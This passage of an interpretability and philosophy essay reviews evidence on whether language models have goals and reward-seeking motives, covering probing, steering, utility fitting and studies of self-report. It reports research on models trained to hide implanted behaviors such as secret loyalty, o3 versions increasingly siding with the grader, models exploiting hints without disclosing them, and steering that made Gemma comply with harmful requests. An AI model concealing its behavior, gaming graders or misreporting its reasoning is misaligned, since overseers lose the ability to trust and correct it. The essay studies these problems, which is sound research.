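Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model whose goal comes from its instructions. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text description of a grid with walls and told it to walk to a goal square one move at a time. In grids from 7 to 15 squares wide, about 87% of its moves were on a shortest path. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always moving right.

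The model also had a bias toward keys that nothing in its instructions called for. In grids where it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it always collected the key. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In other grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key 67.3% of the time.

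Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, but they didn't test this claim about its training. One could instead explain the moves by assigning keys a small positive reward weight. That would fit the moves, but so would a habit of approaching keys that involves no weighing.

The researchers then tried to read the grid from the model's activations, recorded just before it began to reason. From these activations and a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70% to 76% of squares, and a linear probe for 39%. The decoded maps were blurry and marked several squares near the goal as the goal. Even in the largest grids, though, the squares rated most likely to hold the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps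 from the true ones.

If the model acts on an internal map, its moves should make sense on that map, even when they are mistakes on the real grid. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

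This conclusion is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they seem. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some mistaken moves will match the decoded map by chance. The model's moves also fit the real grid (87%) better than the decoded map (82.5%). We would expect the opposite if the model acted on the decoded map. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurry map to a single best guess for each location. When they allowed several candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the moves fit the decoded maps better than the real grid, but allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal.

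A more direct test is to change the map. In preliminary experiments, the researchers patched in activations copied from runs in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer at positions like those where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or at the last token (a word or piece of a word) before the move. These results don't identify an internal map as the cause of the moves, because patching the grid description in every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, and patching the last token in every layer is close to replacing the decision itself.

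The probing results support half of the mechanism claim, that the model encodes the goal, or at least its location. The patching results don't establish that the model's choices depend on that encoding, but they don't rule it out either, because the model may hold other copies of the information. Arghal and colleagues call establishing causal links "an open challenge".

Other researchers have also found that what works best for reading a model's activations may not be what works best for changing them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied directions, which are lists of numbers with one for each activation. A direction can be used to detect a concept, or added to the activations to steer the model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best changed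 it. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, found that the parts of a model where a behavior is most visible aren't necessarily where intervening works best. So an auditor who finds a goal with a probe can't assume that the same place controls behavior.

### Preferences between outcomes

A map or a value estimate could serve almost any goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a ranking of outcomes in language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

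They fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, using the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has a utility 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Circular preferences, which no set of utilities can describe, were rare. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three options circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the utilities from a model's activations. In the largest models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They conclude that the activations contain representations of utility, though this evidence comes only from probes.

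The paper also reports exchange rates between lives. For example, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves have the same utility. The model never has to state the ratio, and a large ratio doesn't require a strong preference. Suppose that a is 0.1 for both countries, so the model barely responds to the number of lives, and that b is 0.23 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, since 0.1 × ln 10 is about 0.23. With variances of 0.5, this model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time.

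### Do these preferences depend on the question?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell criticized these results in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They suspected that GPT-4o had appeared to value nationalities differently because Mazeika and colleagues gave it no option to rate them equally. When they asked it to compare the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favored some countries, but on a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair.

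They also found that several models' answers to survey questions changed with details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the options ran from most to least important or the reverse. These changes were often larger than the typical difference between countries' answers to the same questions.

The best reply comes from the original paper. Mazeika and colleagues expected framing to affect the answers, so they combined results from both orders of the options and fitted probabilities instead of treating each answer as final. They also point out that a model may deny favoring any nationality when asked outright, while the pattern of its choices suggests otherwise. A person might likewise tick "no preference" on a form but lean consistently one way when forced to choose. Random effects of wording would produce many more preference cycles than they found. In open-ended questions, such as which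 painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

This is a good reply to the charge that the preferences are just noise, but a less convincing defense of the exchange rates. Those rates wrongly predict GPT-4o's answers on the five-point scale for every pair of countries. The claim about behavior therefore holds for forced choices, but it may fail when the model has other options.

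Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences affect anything beyond such choices. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit. They then asked each model to write a competition entry, such as an essay or a grant abstract. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which outcome each entry would fund.

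The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better entries, since those written after a plea to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no sponsor.

The utilities that predicted nearly every choice these models made did not predict their effort, so we can't explain how well the models write by saying that they want the outcome they ranked highest. A preference for one good cause over another may be too weak to affect an essay, or the models may act on such preferences only when they are choosing directly.

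### Steering a model's choice of task

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) intervened on the representation of a preference. They showed Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, two tasks at a time, let it choose which to do, and fitted utilities to its choices. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87, or 0.83 for topics left out of the probe's training. A probe trained on another model's representation of the same text did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain these results.

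The probe's scores also changed when the model's preferences did. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the probe scored tasks involving cheese higher, in line with the model's choices. The probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe reversed this order, but the comparison probe didn't.

The researchers then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Going from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised the chance that Gemma would choose the steered task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

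This study gives better evidence than the others for a mechanism claim about preference. The explanation "It chose to write the poem because it represented the poem as the more favorable task" refers to a representation inside Gemma, and changing that representation changes the choice as the explanation implies. But Gilg and colleagues seem to have edited something like the corridor planner's value estimates, which measure how good an option is, and not the weights that make it good. To show that Gemma weights honesty above helpfulness, they would have to find how much honesty contributes to a task's score, change that contribution, and see the choices shift across many tasks.

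The direction may also represent something broader than preference, such as general approval or willingness. This would fit the findings that the probe scored true statements differently from false ones and that steering along the direction could make Gemma comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Gilg and colleagues say that other, independent directions also track Gemma's preferences.

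In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering along the probe's direction had no comparable effect. The models' different designs may explain this, or the larger model may represent preferences in a way that is harder to change from a single layer. Someone who had only the probe results would have been more confident about Qwen, even though the causal evidence is missing there.

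### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

Researchers can check a claim about what reinforcement learning did to a model by comparing the model's internals before and after. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder. This network learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each set of activations as a sum of just a few of them. People can often work out what a feature represents from the text where it is most active.

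Du and colleagues built a single dictionary from the activations of the original model and of versions saved during training, then kept it fixed. With separate dictionaries for before and after training, feature 500 in one might have nothing to do with feature 500 in the other, because the numbering is arbitrary. The change in a feature is its average activation in the final version minus its average activation in the original.

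They applied this method to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters as it trained on math problems. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the late layers, near the output. The features that became stronger mostly represented arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Those that became weaker related more to the content of the problem, such as its objects and units.

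Du and colleagues graded answers with a strict grader, which required the correct answer inside a particular wrapper, and a lenient one, which ignored formatting. Reinforcement learning raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed the lenient score much less. When they added the directions of the features that training had strengthened to the original model's activations, its strict score rose to 19.2%. Random directions didn't raise it as high. They estimate that this steering recovers about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

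The explanation "It scores higher because training rewarded correct answers" is therefore misleading for this model. Training did cause the improvement, but the model mostly learned to present answers so that the grader could find them. Du and colleagues also cite work by Shao and colleagues in which even spurious rewards made models more accurate by drawing out abilities they already had. In such cases, the explanation fails Woodward's test, because the model would still have improved if an irrelevant reward had replaced the reward for correct answers.

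Longer training had a larger effect on reasoning. After another 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small group of features that the model needed for arithmetic, but adding them to the original model recovered little of the gain. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain as it writes, and that adding a fixed direction can't reproduce it.

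None of the features that Du and colleagues describe represents reward or ranks outcomes. This is little evidence about the leading models, which are much larger and train for much longer. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning went on, so training must have changed how they use information about grading. Building a fixed dictionary for those versions could help identify the change.

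### Audits of models with a known hidden behavior

Auditors of an ordinary model can't check their conclusions against the truth. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this possible by building 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained some on conversations that displayed the behavior and others on invented documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess.

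The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best results came from tools that used another model to write many varied prompts. The best one had the audited model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

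Tools that read or change activations helped less. They were most useful for models that had learned their behavior from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Audits of these models succeeded 46.9% of the time on average across five such tools, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. The tools hardly changed the success rate for models trained on conversations. Steering the models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

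Despite these results, the activations may still have contained the relevant information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce accurate clues that the auditing agent failed to use, sometimes because it couldn't tell them from noise, so a better auditor might learn more from the same tools.

A successful audit supports a claim about behavior, such as that the model acts as if it opposed AI regulation, but it doesn't reveal how the model came to act that way. Sheshadri and colleagues know how because they trained the models, first instilling the behaviors with examples and documents, without a reward. An auditor who correctly identified a behavior but added that the model "was rewarded for it" would be wrong about its origin. Someone who took the reward code recovered from the scripted maze bot for its training reward would make the same mistake.

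Models with implanted behaviors may also be easier to audit than ordinary ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small models using seven training methods. The training strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could find the implanted behavior, even after the researchers accounted for how strongly each model displayed it. The behavior was often harder to find when they mixed examples of it into a normal stage of training, which is more realistic than adding them afterward. A tool that does well on implanted behaviors may therefore do worse on an objective that a model learned in ordinary training.

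### The evidence side by side

| Study | What the researchers read or inferred | What they changed | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The chance of a correct answer, from activations | Set 1% of a layer's neurons to zero | The model needs these neurons to reason; no evidence of a ranking |
| Arghal and colleagues | A rough map and upcoming moves, from activations | Patched activations, with an effect only across all layers | Behavior claim; for the mechanism claim, encoding but not dependence |
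| Mazeika and colleagues | Utilities of outcomes, from choices and activations | No activations | Behavior claim for forced choices |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Utilities of outcomes, from choices | The outcome promised for good work | Behavior claim for choices, but not for effort |
| Gilg and colleagues | How favorable a task is, from activations | Steered Gemma toward one of two tasks | Mechanism claim for Gemma's choice of task, but not for reward weights |
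| Du and colleagues | Features that changed during reinforcement learning | Added the strengthened features to the original model | Training claim, mostly about formatting |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Hidden behaviors, from conversations and activations | Prompts, and activations for some tools | Behavior claim; the researchers already knew the training |

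## Using the agent's own account of its reasons

The easiest way to check a reward explanation is to ask the agent. Language models readily say why they chose something, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. People also readily explain themselves, but their explanations can be sincere and still wrong, as when Davidson's poisoner names the kinder of her two motives.

### What people say about their own choices

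In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but when the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by remembering what did. For example, the weave of a stocking is a plausible reason to like it, but its place on a table isn't. On this view, people's reports are right whenever the real cause happens to be plausible.

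Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application and rate the applicant. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each fact had influenced their ratings, and outsiders who never saw the application guessed how much such facts would influence such ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description.

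In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. In some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Most of these swaps went unnoticed, and people explained choices they hadn't made, sometimes citing a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Such a detail can't have caused the choice. But people were looking at the wrong face while they answered, so the swap itself may have helped produce the mistaken explanations.

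Critics deny that these experiments show that people have no access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers might pass over the first items they see in favor of later ones. If this habit made the last pair seem softest, someone who said "it felt softest" would be giving a true reason, and position would be a cause of that reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that researchers have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, which is what people introspect on. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that coaching or closer attention might make reports more accurate.

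Some evidence supports this last possibility. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment and found that people noticed far more swaps after an interviewer helped them recall how they had chosen. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts more reliably while working on a task than when someone asks them "why?" afterwards. So people's reports can be informative, but sounding confident or fluent isn't a good guide to which reports are.

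### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

A language model's stated reason is an output with its own causes, just like its action. Suppose a model steers a robot left and later writes, "I weighted speed above safety." The weighting that produced the turn may also have produced the sentence. But the sentence might come from human writing about robots, in which case the model would have written it whatever caused the turn. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls a report grounded if changing the internal property it describes would change the report, which is Woodward's criterion with the report as the effect.

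Each part of a model's output depends on the text it has already written, so reasoning written before an answer can help cause that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. The reasoning can still leave out other causes. To look for such omissions, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

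Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt, models picked up the pattern but justified their answers in other ways, as the shoppers did. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models, which reinforcement learning had taught to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This last result is the most worrying for reward explanations, because it concerns behavior that a reward had encouraged.

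Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer key supposedly obtained without permission, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

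DeepSeek-R1's rate in this study was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests this is because the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader standard, and the model may have changed. Classifying the same cases differently also raised the overall rate to 82.6%. These percentages therefore depend on the hint and the judge as well as the model. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers, so people who see only the final answer learn less.

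Even when a model acknowledges using a hint, that doesn't show that its report is grounded in its use of the hint. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that a hint might separately cause a model to use it and to mention it. The report would then be accurate, but the model would have mentioned the hint even if it hadn't used it.

Models can also fail to mention reasoning that affected their answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their answers. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and the much larger Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each written step affects a model's final answer. When a prompt gave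 a small Qwen model a cue, most of its responses contained no step that had much effect on the answer.

These hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar problems without them. For example, a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and give an argument each time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) proposes a more general test, which is to run the counterfactual experiments that an explanation implies.

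### Asking a model for its weights

The experiments closest to reward explanations use weights that the researchers chose. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character always picked the option with the higher weighted total, a rule of the same form as R = w · φ. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

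The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per character and used those choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they showed it more pairs of options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice. The stated weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

Common sense can't explain this, because a random weight is as likely to favor small condos as large ones. The original models hadn't seen the characters' choices, and the weights they stated correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with those the fine-tuned models used. The original models resemble Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers, and here the agents clearly did better. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred their weights from their choices, since they had made those choices in other conversations.

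Training improved the reports. Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on examples of correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest value found in people, about 0.80. Reports also improved for new characters whose weights the researchers had never set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

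It is still unclear whether the models had access to the causes of their choices. In a summary of *Self-Interpretability*, the researchers describe an alternative they call cached self-knowledge. Fine-tuning may have produced both the habit of choosing large condos and a stored fact, "Macbeth prefers large condos", which the model repeats when asked. The model's report would then be true without depending on the process that makes the choice. If later training changed that process but not the stored fact, the report would become false, so asking the model again after such training would help distinguish the two possibilities.

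Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this the most carefully controlled positive result on self-report, but they agree that it does not rule out cached self-knowledge. They also note that someone who can watch the model's choices can estimate its weights, as the researchers did. This matters under the stricter definition that Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which requires introspection to be more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses no more computation.

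A report can depend on an internal state and still misdescribe it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that Claude models could sometimes detect when he added a concept's vector to their activations. Singh and colleagues ran a version of this test on open-weight models. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward the concept, with lines such as "All you want to talk about is poetry". Four models often classified these trials as tampering too. These models seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify its cause.

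In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a shared cause of choices and reports. They trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices, without any examples of self-report, and tested it during training. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can thus act on a set of weights well before it can state them.

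Removing the trained changes layer by layer suggested that the later checkpoint stored its preferences five or six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that this lets the model's existing machinery for talking about things use those preferences. To test this, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. It had failed to report its weights accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

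They then taught new characters to copies of both checkpoints, which gave 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to choices and to reports. On a scale where 1 means identical contributions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored more of the performance on the other task in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

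This is the best evidence so far that accurate reports can share a cause with the choices they describe. If both depend on the same stored weights, the report is informative about what produced the action, even if the model never observes itself deciding. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score for one model doesn't show that its report is ungrounded. The preferences were also simple and linear, and other models' preferences may be harder to report.

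### Four readings of "to get higher reward"

Reports about reward itself are harder to interpret. Suppose a model writes, "To get higher reward, I should do X," and then does X. Turner, who argues that reinforcement learning won't by default make reward an agent's main goal, lists four possible readings. The sentence may also have no effect on what the model does. An auditor can test this by deleting it before the model continues. If the model does X anyway, the sentence wasn't needed, though the motive it describes could still be real.

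When a model cites "reward" as its reason, it may be using the word as shorthand for doing the task well. To test this, an auditor can make the task and the score conflict, for instance by having a user ask for an odd number when the grader rewards even ones. A model that only meant doing the task well should give an odd number.

The model may be imitating what it has read about how AIs think. Højmark and colleagues' method of training copies of a model on invented documents could test this. Both copies would read the same facts about the grader, but one would read that AI systems seek reward and the other that they are indifferent to it. If the second copy stops following the score, the stereotype of reward-seeking AI was driving the behavior. If it still follows the score but stops talking about reward, the model was imitating a way of speaking.

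The model may want reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The test is to convince the model that the system will record its score but nobody will ever use it. A model that wanted reward only as a means should then go back to the task.

If the model wants reward for its own sake, it should keep following the score in all of these tests, and even give up other things it might want in exchange for a higher score.

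| Reading | Task and score conflict | Same conflict, after reading that AIs are indifferent to reward | Same conflict, with a score that has no consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose wording | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task |
| Imitation that affects actions | Follows the score | Does the task | Follows the score |
| Reward as a means | Follows the score | Follows the score | Does the task |
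| Reward as an end | Follows the score | Follows the score | Follows the score |

A late version of o3 followed the score in the odd-number test. This is evidence against the loose-wording reading in that test, but it doesn't rule out the other readings. The last two tests work only if the model believes what it has read. A model that followed scores out of habit, without any desire behind it, would also look as if it wanted reward as an end.

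### How much a self-report should raise confidence

A report should raise confidence in an explanation to the extent that the model would be less likely to give it if the explanation were false. In terms of odds,

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | explanation true) / P(report | explanation false).

If the model would output "speed above safety" whether or not that was its reason for acting, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report provides no evidence about the reason. This is likely when an outsider would have guessed the same reason.

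The experiments on stated weights give a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio in favorable cases. If stated and measured weights follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the model's report ranks two attributes correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For GPT-4o before it was trained to report its weights, this probability is about 68%, which gives a ratio of 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. If the model says it weights speed above safety, someone who was 20% confident of this beforehand should become about 35% confident.

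| Model | Correlation | Correct ranking | 20% confidence becomes | 50% confidence becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, early checkpoint | 0.25 | 58% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, before training on self-report | 0.54 | 68% | 35% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, after training on self-report | 0.74 | 77% | 45% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, later checkpoint | 0.83 | 81% | 52% | 81% |

These increases apply only to the behavior claim, and only for models and questions like the ones the researchers tested. For another model, an auditor would first have to measure how accurately it reports weights the auditor already knows. A report supports the mechanism claim only if there is evidence that the report is grounded. A report provides little evidence about training, since GPT-4o learned its weights from examples, not rewards.

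A model's silence about a reason can be even less informative. Suppose a model never mentions hints that didn't affect it, and an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that one hint did. If the model acknowledges 89.9% of the hints that affect it, its silence should lower the auditor's estimate to about 9%. If it acknowledges 25%, the estimate should fall only to 43%, and at 2% it should barely move. Denials from models trained not to confess, like those in the hidden-behavior audits, deserve similarly little weight.

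Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character, which reduces random variation between reports. But if all ten come from the same mistaken stored fact, they will be consistent and still wrong.

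## Whether a reliable pattern can be a cause without a reward inside the agent

Suppose an agent goes to the cheese in every corridor anyone builds, and researchers who search its network find nothing that encodes the value of cheese. As far as they can tell, the mechanism claim is false. Yet it still seems odd to deny that the agent went right because it was after the cheese. Perhaps a pattern in the agent's behavior can make a reward explanation true, even if there is no reward inside the agent.

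### Goals as patterns in behavior

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives this idea its best defense. People take what he calls the intentional stance when they predict what something will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. In his view, to have a goal is to be reliably predictable in this way. Critics suspected that this puts goals in the observer's mind, so he proposed a test for when a pattern is really there. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. A pattern is real if some such description is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

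The same test works for goals. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, there are 999,000 ways to place an agent and a piece of cheese in different cells, so listing the agent's move in each takes 999,000 bits. If the agent always approaches the cheese, the phrase "step toward the cheese" can replace the list. At 8 bits per character, the phrase takes 176 bits, plus a fixed amount to define the words. If the agent goes the wrong way in 100 of the arrangements, each exception adds about 20 bits, and the description is still far shorter than the list. For an agent that always moves right, the phrase would be wrong half the time and wouldn't shorten the description.

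Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Some shapes travel across the grid, and in principle one could build a computer out of them that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict this computer's future perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells. An observer who realized it was playing chess could instead work out White's best move in their head and make a good prediction.

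This shows how much a goal can help with prediction, but a chess program usually contains a formula for scoring positions, so the example doesn't show that a goal needs no inner encoding. Dennett supports that claim with an analogy to birds' wings, which follow the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird states them. Selection can likewise produce behavior that follows a sensible rule without putting a copy of the rule inside the agent. In an anecdote from his earlier work that is closer to the present question, a chess programmer complained that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful prediction of how the program played, but the habit came from other rules working together, and no line of code stated it.

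Dennett also argues that such patterns have causal effects. In his example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passersby affects the crowd more than changing its color. He concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has "ipso facto discovered a causal power".

Two observers, Brown and Jones, may attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman, Ella. Each allows for some errors and predicts her well overall, but they disagree about particular cases, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. If neither predicts her better in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right. He accepts this consequence of his view, though many people find it hard to believe. The same would be true of two sets of reward weights that predicted an agent equally well.

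### Rocks, thermostats and observers

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out how easy it is to attribute goals to things. One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling out such cases requires a further principle, and the paper argues that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

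Dennett's test partly answers this. If a device is stuck at 20 degrees, saying that it "wants 20 degrees" gives the same predictions as saying that it is stuck there, and is no shorter. With a working thermostat, the goal lets us predict that it will heat a cold room and stop when the room is warm. But the observer still decides how much a goal must add before it counts.

Rajcic and Søgaard think goals can't be measured objectively under Dennett's approach, because it allows several interpretations to be equally valid. They are just as skeptical that goals can be found inside the agent. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' raw parameters did no better than chance at identifying the task. This is weak evidence that goals have no inner encoding, since researchers found the cheese's location in the maze network by reading its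 activations rather than its parameters. Their better evidence is a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, in which brain activity tracked progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice didn't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it.

They are right that the observer chooses which goals to test, but whether a chosen goal predicts new behavior doesn't depend on the observer. Dennett remarks that although people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, nobody has got rich by betting on them.

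### A machine that looks everything up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any hour-long test of conversation, though he thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

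The example works equally well against inferring goals from behavior. Suppose the programmers write all the machine's lines as a car salesman would. The machine will answer every objection and steer every conversation toward a sale, so attributing the goal of selling cars to it predicts what it says very well. Yet nothing it does while running depends on whether a line brings a sale closer, so it seems to pursue no goal.

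Dennett replied that such a machine could never exist. With only ten sensible remarks at each of 100 turns, the list would contain 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that converses this well must therefore produce its answers in a way that needs less storage. Block answered that a machine need only be possible in principle to refute a definition of intelligence in terms of behavior.

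I think both are right, but about different questions. If having a goal means behaving in a certain way, Block's machine has one, and people who find that absurd should reject the definition. The example is a serious worry about real agents only when the table would be small. The seven-cell corridor has 42 arrangements of agent and cheese in different cells, so an agent could easily store a move for each. A chatbot that handles endless new requests can't be working from a complete table, although this doesn't show that it ranks outcomes.

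### What behavior settles, and what it leaves to the mechanism

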